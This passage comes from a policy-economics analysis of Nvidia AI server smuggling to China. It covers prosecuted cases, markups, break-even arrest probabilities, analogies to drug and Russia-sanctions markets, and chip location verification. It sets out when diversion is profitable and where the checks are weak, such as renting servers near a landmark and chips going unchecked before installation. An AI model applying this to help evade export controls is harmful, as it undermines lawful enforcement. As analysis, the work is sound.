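Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

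The Justice Department's announcement gives no fees or profit margins. Both of its dollar figures are what the intermediary paid Supermicro, before any smuggling markup. B200 servers sold in China for about 50% above the US price that July. At that premium, the $510 million worth of servers would have sold for roughly $765 million. Full VAT would have taken $88 million of the $255 million markup, leaving $167 million to pay the intermediary, the brokers, the shipping company and the sellers in China. If each server cost $300,000, there were 1,700 of them, and about $98,000 was left per server.

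The arrival of so many servers within a few weeks may also help explain why B200 prices fell between mid-May and July. Some of the diverted servers probably went straight to customers who had ordered them, but those customers then had less reason to buy from other traders.

Jay Clayton, the US attorney whose office brought the case, said the scheme's purpose was "to drive sales and generate revenues". If Liaw and Chang mainly wanted more sales for Supermicro, they did not need a share of the Chinese markup. The smugglers would then have paid very little for the most valuable service, getting the orders approved. The announcement does not rule out side payments, and evidence at Liaw's trial may show whether there were any.

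### Payments in the smaller cases

The government investigation named Operation Gatekeeper led to Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who bought H100 baseboards from Lenovo. Court documents cited in Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) show that his company, Hao Global, agreed to buy 7,032 H100s and H200s for $160.8 million, or about $22,900 each. Investigators said that about $50 million worth reached China and that they prevented the export of another $100 million worth.

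Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to help pay for the chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Using the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that reached China. At the $22,500 Hsu paid for each H100 in his first purchase, those chips cost $40 million. If the buyers sent $50 million for them alone, the markup was 25%, or about $45,000 for every eight chips. Some of the money was probably for chips that never left the United States, which would make the markup smaller. Investigators valued the chips that reached China at about $50 million, and by that estimate the transfers included almost no markup.

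The Janford Realtor case, named after a Florida company that sold no real estate, involves much less money. The defendants allegedly exported 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and agents disrupted two later shipments, according to Fortune (2025). The US Department of Justice says the group received over $3.89 million from China. That is about $9,700 per chip, close to the usual $10,000 that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024. Sellers in China were asking $22,500 at the time.

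The transfers would therefore have paid for the chips but hardly any of the markup, even if none of the money was for the later shipments. Whoever sold the chips in China may have kept the rest of the markup or paid some of it to the exporters by other means. *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China* reports that, according to the indictment, the conspirators paid each other "kickbacks" or commissions.

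The newest case also shows how incomplete payment records can be. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Dennis puts the wire payments at only $176 million. Subtracting the cost of the servers from those payments would give a large loss, which is implausible.

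### Who keeps the markup

The couriers earned $100 a chip in 2023 and about $1,500 a server in 2026, which suggests that people who handle the chips earn very little. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that workers at a New Jersey warehouse in the Gatekeeper case were paid cash to prepare chips for export. Such workers are easy to replace, so a higher price in Shenzhen does little to raise their pay.

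Selling to the final customer does not seem to require much either. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips from companies without credentials, as part of larger contracts. When many companies can do this work, competition should keep their margins low unless they also control a supply of chips. The Hong Kong broker with 600 H100 servers had such a supply, which may help explain his markup of $83,000 per server.

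Chips were fairly easy to get in 2024. Hao Global had been dormant for a decade when it ordered thousands of them, and Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale. If many people could get chips this way, none could charge much for it, which fits the premium of about 30% at the time.

As the intermediary in the Supermicro case bought more servers, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Someone who can get holds removed is hard to replace and could demand a large share of a $2 million markup.

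A trader would record a payment to an insider as an expense, but any amount above the minimum the insider would have accepted is scarcity rent. The trader's records can therefore overstate the minimum cost of diversion.

### When smuggling pays

The risk of arrest is also part of the cost of diversion, although it appears on no invoice. A simple calculation shows how much risk a trader can accept. Let M be the margin, meaning the sale price minus the purchase price, and c the cost of diverting the server, which the trader pays whether or not the deal succeeds. If the authorities catch the trader, the loss is L. With a probability p of being caught, the expected profit is

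(1 − p)M − pL − c

The trade is profitable on average as long as

p < (M − c) / (M + L)

The table applies this to a server bought at the factory price and sold for $1 million, and to one bought for $1 million abroad and sold for $3 million. In both cases c is $100,000, and a trader who is caught loses the server and pays a fine of twice the sale price.

| | $1 million sale | $3 million sale |
|---|---|---|
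| Purchase price | $550,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Margin (M) | $450,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of diversion (c) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss if caught (L) | $2,550,000 | $7,000,000 |
| Break-even probability | 12% | 21% |

The value of c is an assumption, roughly in line with the markups of 2024 and 2025, and the calculation leaves out VAT. Doubling c to $200,000 would lower the break-even probability to 8% for the $1 million sale but only to 20% for the $3 million sale. At late-2026 prices, somewhat higher transport and concealment costs hardly affect whether smuggling is profitable.

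The size of the fine matters more. Click2Houston reports a maximum fine for each count of $250,000 or twice the value of the goods. According to the US Department of Justice, conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main export-control law, carries a fine of up to $1 million, while Hao Global faced up to twice its gross gain. The break-even probabilities rise to 18% and 27% with a fine of twice the margin, and to 18% and 48% with a flat $1 million fine, so a flat fine deters much less when prices are high.

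A trader may also be unable to pay a fine. Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", according to a prosecutor quoted by KEDT (2025), and Chinese buyers supplied much of its money. If a trader never pays the fine and loses only the server, the $1 million sale is profitable up to a 35% chance of being caught. That threshold rises to 78% if the buyer also paid in advance and bears the loss of the server.

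Prison is left out of the calculation, but the maximum terms are long. The US Department of Justice and its announcement of the Janford charges list the following:

| Charge | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Violating the Export Control Reform Act, or conspiring to | 20 years per count |
| Money laundering | 20 years per count |
| Smuggling | 10 years per count |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | 5 years |

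Prison is hard to express as a loss per server because one prison sentence can cover a whole scheme. Suppose a trader would need $20 million to accept the likely sentence. If he smuggled a single server, no price in this market would offset even a 21% risk of that sentence. Spread over 600 servers, the same sentence adds only $33,000 to the loss on each and lowers the break-even probability for the $1 million sale from 11.7% to 11.5%. Large schemes may bring longer sentences and attract more investigators, but fear of prison should still deter small traders more, if American courts can reach them.

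### Being caught later and being stopped

Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted computing power is eventually detected, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Lacking direct measurements, it based this on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Traders smuggled many chips in 2025, when margins were smaller than in either example in the table, even though a 25% chance of being caught is above both break-even probabilities. Those probabilities would support Nvidia's description of diversion as "a losing proposition across the board", quoted in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*.

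One reason is that detection usually comes after the sale. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates Lui's alleged exports to 2023 and 2024, about two years before his arrest. By then the trader has been paid and the buyer has the server. The only financial loss is the fine, F, so the trade is profitable as long as the probability of a fine is below (M − c)/F. This threshold is 17.5% for the $1 million sale and 32% for the $3 million sale. At a 25% detection rate, the larger sale is profitable even if the government collects every fine in full.

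Epoch AI's rate also includes cases that journalists uncovered. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounts for about 39% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and the evidence against it comes from press reports. Leaving Megaspeed out would reduce the share of diversion that leads to charges to about 15% at most.

The chance that agents stop a particular server is even lower. They prevented about $100 million of exports in Gatekeeper, while about $50 million got through. Prosecutors also allege that $510 million of servers reached China in a few weeks of the Supermicro scheme and more than $300 million in the Lui case. On those figures, agents stopped about a tenth of the goods in the schemes they discovered. If they discover a quarter of all diversion, they stop 2% to 3% of the total. This estimate is very rough because it relies on a few cases, and several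 of the amounts are still allegations.

Traders may also have underestimated the risk. The prosecutor in Gatekeeper called Hsu's conviction in autumn 2025 the first in an AI chip diversion case, so someone deciding whether to ship servers in 2024 would not have known of anyone imprisoned for diverting chips.

Late detection can still end a scheme and make other suppliers more careful, although the servers already smuggled stay in China. Epoch AI expects detection to be easier than interception because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier deals.

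### How a higher premium attracts new sellers

When enforcement cuts supply, the price rises and the remaining sellers earn more on each server. The same risk of being caught may then no longer deter anyone. If that risk is 15%, the trader in the $1 million example loses an average of $100,000 per deal, while the trader in the $3 million example makes an average of $550,000.

The break-even formula also gives the lowest sale price at which smuggling pays. If the fine is twice the sale price, this minimum is (purchase price + c) / (1 − 3p).

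| Chance of being caught | Lowest profitable price, server bought for $550,000 | Lowest profitable price, server bought for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $710,000 | $1.21 million |
| 10% | $930,000 | $1.57 million |
| 15% | $1.18 million | $2 million |
| 20% | $1.63 million | $2.75 million |
| 25% | $2.6 million | $4.4 million |

If traders who buy at $1 million believe they face a 20% risk, nearly all of a $3 million price is the cost of diversion. If they believe the risk is 3%, about $1.8 million of that same price is scarcity rent, which leaves far more profit to attract new sellers.

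Newcomers still need to get servers from somewhere, so enforcement that closes off sources can keep supply down for a while even if the risk is low. But the chance of being caught has to rise with the price to deter people who have access. In these examples the fine grows with the sale, so that chance would never have to exceed one-third, though it might with a flat fine.

Some of the extra risk may come without extra spending. If the number of smuggled servers halves and the number of investigators stays the same, investigators can give each server twice as much attention. But funding per server is low. BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million, the figure CNAS used in 2025, is about $1,600 per server smuggled that year on Epoch AI's median estimate, and it also has to cover many other goods. The alleged shipments from Supermicro in April and May 2025 were worth nine times that budget.

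Manufacturers' checks can stop a server before it leaves, without relying on the threat of arrest. But a rising premium increases what smugglers can offer someone inside the company to let an order through. On the figures above, they had about $98,000 per server to divide in the summer of 2025. In the $3 million example, they have $1.9 million after other costs.

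## Illegal drugs and sanctioned goods in Russia as comparisons

Drug researchers have long asked whether tougher enforcement raises prices. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman gave the standard theory in "Risks and Prices" (1986), which argues that dealers pass the cost of enforcement on to their customers. Some of that cost is ordinary expense, such as replacing drugs that police seize. The rest is the extra money dealers want for risking prison or being shot, just as miners earn more than construction workers because their work is more dangerous. Under this theory, much of a dealer's apparent profit is therefore a cost.

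Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, give an estimate of what made up the US retail price of cocaine in 1990:

| Component | Share of the retail price |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Retail labor | 13% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Seizures of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
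| Higher-level labor | about 3% |
| Packaging, processing and inventory | about 2% |
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |

What smugglers charge to import drugs is also mostly payment for risk. A kilogram of cocaine costs less than $1,500 when it leaves Colombia and about $15,000 in Miami, while a courier company would fly a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for under $50. Caulkins and Reuter treat the increase of about $13,500 in the price of cocaine as a cost, because many smugglers compete to offer the service.

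The Live in the Future essay took a 50% premium on H100 servers as a sign that they were easy to smuggle, since drug markups are so much larger. But percentage markups on drugs are large partly because the drugs cost so little to begin with. A $13,500 markup is 900% on a kilogram of cocaine bought for $1,500, but would be 4.5% on a $300,000 server. The Hong Kong broker's markup in 2024 was $83,000 per server. The dollar figures are not strictly comparable either, because a server is much bulkier than a kilogram of cocaine, but they give no reason to think the broker's service was cheap.

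Drugs also stay illegal until someone uses them. Street dealers often sell less than a gram at a time, so the price of each gram has to include a lot of compensation for risk. A restricted server can be resold legally once it is inside China, so sellers there need little compensation for the risk of prison. Chips would therefore have a smaller percentage markup than cocaine even if smuggling them were very dangerous.

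Seizures, however, cost chip traders more than they cost drug traffickers. If the authorities seized a third of all shipments, traders would have to buy one and a half units for each one they delivered. The extra half gram of cocaine would cost about 50 cents in Colombia, which is little compared with the $100 or more that a gram sells for in Chicago, but the extra half of a $550,000 server would cost $275,000. Agents seem to stop 2% to 3% of server shipments, so replacing lost servers adds only $11,000 to $17,000 to the cost of each one delivered.

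### More prisoners and lower prices

Illegal drugs became much cheaper in the United States as enforcement got tougher, although Reuter and Kleiman's theory implies that prices should have risen. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much, after adjusting for purity and inflation. Heroin prices fell too. The estimated number of chronic users of both drugs fell by a third between 1988 and 2000, so rapid growth in the number of users probably didn't offset the tougher enforcement by diluting the risk to each seller.

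Most of the fall in cocaine prices came in the 1980s, while consumption was still growing. Supply must have grown faster than demand, as it did for H100s in China in 2024. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that larger smuggling and retail operations had lower costs. *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, by Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, models a market in which dealers' violence imposes costs on their rivals, so that tougher enforcement can lower prices. That mechanism is unlikely to matter much for chips.

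Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt (2004) found that imprisonment raised cocaine prices modestly. Prices still fell over the long term, but they might have fallen further if fewer dealers had gone to prison.

Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* and concluded that prohibition keeps drug prices far above what they would be in a legal market. They found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices further. However, the studies were few and all had serious problems, so an effect could exist that nobody has measured well.

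This evidence comes from a market where enforcement is already heavy. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that American governments spent about $40 billion a year on drug control in the late 2000s, roughly three-quarters of it on enforcement. BIS's enforcement budget in 2025 was $55 million. Other agencies also investigate chip smuggling, but total spending on it is surely far lower than on drug enforcement. Caulkins and Reuter believe that a modest level of enforcement achieves most of what prohibition can, so the first serious effort against chip smuggling could raise prices even if another billion dollars for drug enforcement would not.

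### Sudden shortages

Drug prices do sometimes jump. Caulkins and Reuter list these changes in the price of a pure gram:

| Drug and country | Years | Price increase |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, United States | 1989–1990 | 24% |
| Crack, United States | 1989–1990 | 28% |
| Methamphetamine, United States | 1994–1995 | 59% |
| Methamphetamine, United States | 1997–1998 | 44% |
| Heroin, Australia | 2000–2001 | 200% |

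These are changes in annual averages, which hide the peaks. At its worst, the cocaine shortage of 1989 and 1990 raised prices by 50% to 100%. Most such increases disappear within a year or two because smugglers find other routes and suppliers. Heroin in Australia was an exception and still cost twice its old price in 2003.

The events before the Australian shortage suggest that breaking up a smuggling network matters more than seizing its goods. In 2000 authorities seized 126 kilograms of heroin in Bangkok and about 100 kilograms in Vancouver from an organization that supplied Australia and Canada, but neither seizure noticeably affected the market. The Vancouver investigation then led police to a front company in Fiji. They dismantled it in October, which exposed the group's method of concealment and removed several important smugglers. Some observers credit this operation with starting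 the shortage, though others dispute it.

The Supermicro case may be similar, because ending such a large alleged scheme would have removed an important route as well as the servers in transit. Caulkins and Reuter argue that removing suppliers does the most damage in a young market, where few people have the necessary contacts. In an older market, the remaining dealers can order more from their own suppliers. The would-be brokers Caijing described, who could not find any servers to sell, seem to fit a young market. But Gate of the Era sold nearly $400 million of servers within months of its founding, which does not fit.

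The B300's price rose by 400% to 450% between late 2025 and late 2026, more than the price of any drug in the table. Use of some Chinese AI models grew six- or sevenfold between December and March, faster than drug use usually grows, so there is reason to doubt that lost supply alone caused the price increase.

### Enforcement and sellers' revenue

Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman compared the effects of enforcement and a tax on a market in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006). Enforcement increases sellers' total revenue when demand is inelastic, meaning that buyers cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price rises. A 10% price increase raises revenue by 4.5% if sales fall by 5%, but lowers it by 6.5% if sales fall by 15%.

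Buyers in the invented example from the first section are quite sensitive to price. When diversion costs increase, the price rises from $750,000 to $1 million, sales halve and monthly revenue falls from $750 million to $500 million. If sales had fallen by only a tenth, revenue would have risen to $900 million, giving smugglers more money to spend on evading the authorities. Caijing's account of buyers who wanted servers at any cost suggests that demand in 2026 was closer to this second case.

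Becker and his colleagues concluded that taxing a legal good can reduce consumption more than banning it and punishing the sellers. The 25% that the US government planned to collect on H200 sales resembles such a tax, but it was too small to discourage many buyers, and Beijing blocked the imports.

Extra spending by buyers is also a weaker objection to export controls than to drug laws. Drug users who pay more may commit more crimes to get the money, whereas raising Chinese AI companies' costs is part of the purpose of export controls. The harm from these companies' extra spending comes from what smugglers do with the revenue.

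### What Russia pays for controlled goods

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries banned exports that had made up 36% of the value of Russian imports, according to *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). Customs records still cover much of Russia's trade, including goods from countries that did not join the sanctions. Dividing a shipment's declared value by its quantity gives an approximate price. This price has an advantage over a quote in Shenzhen because the goods crossed a border, but traders can misstate values, and one customs category may include both cheap and expensive products.

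In *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, Simola (2023) of the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies used Chinese export records to compare what Russia and other countries pay for 34 categories of military and dual-use goods. From the first half of 2021 to the first half of 2023, the median price rose by 78% for exports to Russia and 12% for exports elsewhere. A general rise in Chinese manufacturing costs would have affected both groups, so it cannot explain the difference.

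*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) repeats the comparison between Russia and other buyers for Chinese and Turkish exports, and adds one between sanctioned goods and goods that Russia could still buy freely. Its main result for China, as reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), is that prices of controlled goods rose by 87% for Russia and 9% for other countries between 2021 and 2024, so Russian prices rose about 72% relative to everyone else's. The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13% (Ma, 2025, *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*), so the price per bearing doubled.

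Korhonen and Simola interpret the higher prices as evidence that sanctions limit Russia's access to the goods it needs. But a Chinese company selling its own bearings to Russia can charge more because its Western competitors are gone, without smuggling anything or taking on a smuggler's risk. Simola could not tell how much of the increase came from this pricing power and how much came from what Chinese firms charged to resell sanctioned European products.

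Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, came closer to separating the two. They compared prices in Russian import declarations, which include freight and insurance, with prices in the exporters' declarations, which don't. For high-priority military goods from countries without sanctions, the price at the Russian border rose by 122%. Exporters' prices rose by about 45%, and the ratio of the Russian import price to the exporters' price rose by 53%. Together, these increases compound to 122%.

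They attribute the 53% to freight and insurance, although it could include a middleman's markup if a trader bought and resold the goods along the way. They attribute the rise in exporters' prices mainly to larger profit margins, partly because, across Russian imports overall, re-exported Western goods had not risen in price more than other goods. For high-priority goods, however, the estimated price increase was 58% for re-exports and 43% for the rest, and the first figure is so uncertain that smuggling costs could still explain some of the increase.

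The size of Russia's premium also depends heavily on the reference price. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia paid China about 300% more for high-priority goods in 2025 than China's other customers did. Across all of Russia's suppliers, its premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war. Russia had also paid China a premium before the invasion, perhaps because it bought in smaller quantities or chose better products, so sanctions cannot explain the full 300%.

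The Russian data include a record of volume, which the chip market lacks. Risinger and Hilgenstock report that the value of Russia's high-priority imports fell by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms industry needed more of them. Lower volume at higher prices points to tighter supply. Emlinger and Lefebvre give the fall in volume less weight because new suppliers had fully replaced the lost imports in 73% of high-priority categories by 2023. However, they count small and large categories equally and rely partly on Russian declarations, while Risinger and Hilgenstock total the value of sales reported by other countries.

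In December 2023 President Biden authorized sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* presents a model in which such penalties reduce the incentive to re-export restricted goods, which should reduce supply and raise prices. But Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate increase in the premium. Banks may have reacted slowly, or buyers may have found other ways to pay. A flat price in the weeks after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule has failed.

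The Bank of Finland's approach would also work for chips. In 2026 the price in China of Nvidia's restricted RTX 6000 Pro card rose up to 160%, while that of the RTX 5060 Ti, which Nvidia can export freely, rose about 60%. The restricted card's price rose roughly 60% relative to the unrestricted card's. The two cards have different buyers and the prices cover different months, so this is only a rough illustration. A proper comparison would track many restricted and unrestricted products, in China and elsewhere, on the same dates.

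### Nvidia servers in Russia

Trade records also cover some restricted Nvidia servers. Shreya, an Indian drug company, exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, according to a Bloomberg investigation reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024). The 998 servers with available specifications all contained H100s. The shipments were worth $300 million, or about $270,000 per server. TechSpot reports an average price of $260,000 and adds that the exports were legal under Indian trade rules.

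If the declared price was complete, Russian buyers paid 4% to 10% less than the official H100 server price of $280,000 to $300,000 that an ordinary American customer would pay. Similar servers were selling in China for $350,000 to $386,000 that year, so buyers in Shenzhen paid a premium of at least 17%.

Diversion costs may really have differed, because a company that can export openly doesn't need to hide its shipments from its own customs service. But Shreya still had to obtain servers that US and European rules barred from Russia, and probably no one would do that without charging extra. The declared value may have covered only the hardware, with the fees paid separately, or the Russian importers may have added their markup when they resold the servers. The Chinese tax invoices from 2025 have a similar weakness because they record a sale within one corporate group. Such records are good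 evidence that hardware changed hands, but they can omit most of the premium.

The published figures for Shreya omit what the final users in Russia paid. Prices from Iran would also be useful, because Iranian buyers face US controls but Iran lacks China's large market and chip industry. If they buy mainly from dealers like the Shenzhen vendor who said he sold to Iranians, they presumably pay the Chinese price plus the cost of moving the server again, and their premium would reflect Chinese demand as much as enforcement against Iran.

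### Why chips are different

Cocaine is used up when someone takes it, but a chip works for years. Enforcement that halves the supply of cocaine roughly halves consumption. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smugglers brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, including 480,000 in 2025. If enforcement cut smuggling in 2026 to half the 2025 level, China's stock of smuggled computing power would still grow to about 900,000 H100-equivalents, minus any chips that wore out. A higher price may therefore show that fewer chips are arriving, but the number Chinese companies have can still be growing.

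Because chips last, expectations about future rules can also move their prices. Cocaine users have much less reason to plan ahead in this way.

Chips, unlike cocaine, also become obsolete, which can lower their price without any change in enforcement. This happened when traders sold off their H100s because the H200 was about to appear. Drug researchers adjust prices for purity, and adjusting chip prices for speed similarly makes different generations easier to compare. An H100 server cost $350,000 in China in September 2024, or about $44,000 per chip. A B300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so a B300 server at $3 million costs about $150,000 per H100-equivalent. The price of a server rose more than eightfold, but the price of computing power rose only about 3.5-fold. The premium does not need this adjustment if it compares the same model in both countries.

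Smuggled servers also come without Nvidia's support, which makes them less valuable than legal ones. Repairs cost little compared with the 2026 premiums, but for a large cluster, downtime could matter more than the cost of repairs.

The most important difference between drugs and chips is who can produce them. Caulkins and Reuter found that attempts to reduce drug production rarely affected supply in rich countries for long, because other farmers took over. More than two million people worked in Afghan opium production in the mid-2000s. Nvidia, however, designs every chip in this trade, and no newcomer can supply more of them when the price rises. This gives export controls an advantage that drug enforcement has never had, but it also means Nvidia's production decisions can change the premium even when smugglers' risks stay the same.

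## How location verification would change the premium

Because Nvidia designs the chips, it can also change how they behave after a sale. Supporters of location verification want exported AI chips to confirm their location so that investigators can learn of a diversion within weeks instead of years. The check would make smuggled chips more expensive to supply, which would raise the premium, but it might also make them less useful to buyers, which would lower it.

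### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal for location verification is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). On May 15, eight House members introduced a matching bill that would require AI chipmakers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026 (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

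The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the Act. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. At a hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

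The bill doesn't specify a method, but it directs the Commerce Department to require verification techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. These could include inspections, written statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The effect on the premium depends heavily on which method is chosen. A front company loses almost nothing by signing a false statement, so a rule that accepted statements alone would hardly raise the cost of diversion.

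Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, one of the House sponsors, had wanted regulators to stop chips from starting up if they lacked the right export license, besides location verification. The bill now states that it must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area.

### Nvidia's tracking software

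In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free program that lets data-center owners monitor their chips. According to Converge Digest, software on each server sends readings such as power use, temperature and hardware errors to a service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses these readings and communication delays to check whether chips are at authorized sites.

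The program was initially optional for customers. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the program mandatory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that BIS can audit where their chips are. The company said the program already covered more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips to China in 2025.

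Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chip models covered and did not say what would happen to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). One likely penalty is worse access to Nvidia, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers must join a monitoring program to qualify for official partner status. For a company that diverts servers, losing future orders could cost more than a fine. If it expected to divert 500 more servers at a profit of $500,000 each, a failed check would cost it $250 million in profit.

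The requirement would have missed some known cases, though, because neither Hsu, the Texas businessman, nor the Janford group in Florida was a foreign neocloud. A law that covers only declared exports would also miss such cases, since smugglers who buy in the United States do not declare where the chips are really going. To catch them, Nvidia would have to put the check on chips sold to American customers too, and someone would have to notice when those chips disappeared.

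### How a timing check works

Nvidia's recent chips each hold a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. A timing check uses the key in four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its reply in advance.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature to confirm which chip sent it.
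4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways. For a round trip of t milliseconds, the limit is

maximum distance = 200 km × t / 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 1,000 km away.

A landmark in Singapore could easily verify that a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, is nearby, because the reply would take only a few milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a 5-millisecond reply would rule it out. A reply in 40 milliseconds would prove little, because a busy network or an indirect cable could make a reply from Johor take that long. Congestion can only add time, so the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. The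 time the chip takes to sign its reply also counts, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark.

Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within the limit set by each. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, while Voltgrid News cites a Georgetown University research center for 20 miles at best. An error of 50 miles (80 km) corresponds to only 0.8 milliseconds of round-trip delay. Either accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell nearby data centers apart. A timing check also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent a server in Johor without affecting the result.

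The check only works after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. Regulators could reduce this weakness by recording every chip sold and setting a deadline for its first reply, so that a chip that never reported would also trigger an alert.

### Checks that don't depend on the chip

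Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking where chips are. The table gives their ratings and the main drawback of each.

| Method | Effectiveness | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Companies can forge documents |
| On-site inspections | High | Need many inspectors |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Vulnerable to fake footage |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Vulnerable to staging |
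| Random return requests | High | Need a chip registry and secure storage abroad |
| Timing checks | High | Work only after installation |

In a random return request, BIS picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has a day or two to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or another official post. If a company has diverted 20% of its chips and BIS asks for ten, the probability that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the company has diverted only 5%, the probability is 40%. The method also works on older chips that Nvidia's software doesn't support.

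Both returns and timing checks are new to export control, so their high ratings are predictions. Inspections have been used for longer and have sometimes failed. The servers that the Malaysian buyer diverted in 2024 had passed an on-site inspection, and prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants used decoy equipment. A combination would probably work better than any single method, because timing checks could cover most chips cheaply and inspectors could concentrate on sites where chips failed to reply.

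### Effects on sellers and buyers

An alert raises the diverter's chance of being caught, which raises the lowest price at which smuggling is profitable, according to the break-even formula used for the Supermicro case. Early alerts also limit how many servers a scheme can move. A front company that diverts 100 servers a month will have moved 2,400 if investigators discover it after two years, but only 200 if they discover it after two months.

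But verification only detects violations, as Avellar and Grunewald stress, so investigators still have to act on the alerts. They report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but think even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. If investigators ignore most alerts, traders will soon learn that the risk has hardly changed.

Some traders would pay to defeat the location check rather than accept a higher risk. That expense would raise the lowest price at which they could sell, as higher freight costs would. A trader with both options will choose the cheaper one, so an estimate of the premium should not add the full costs of both for the same server.

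Buyers would also pay less for a chip that might stop working or lose access to important software. If a buyer would pay $1 million for a server that was certain to keep working, a 30% chance that it becomes useless soon after delivery would reduce its value to that buyer to $700,000. The discount would be smaller if the failure came later, since a buyer whose server fails halfway through its useful life still gets half the use from it.

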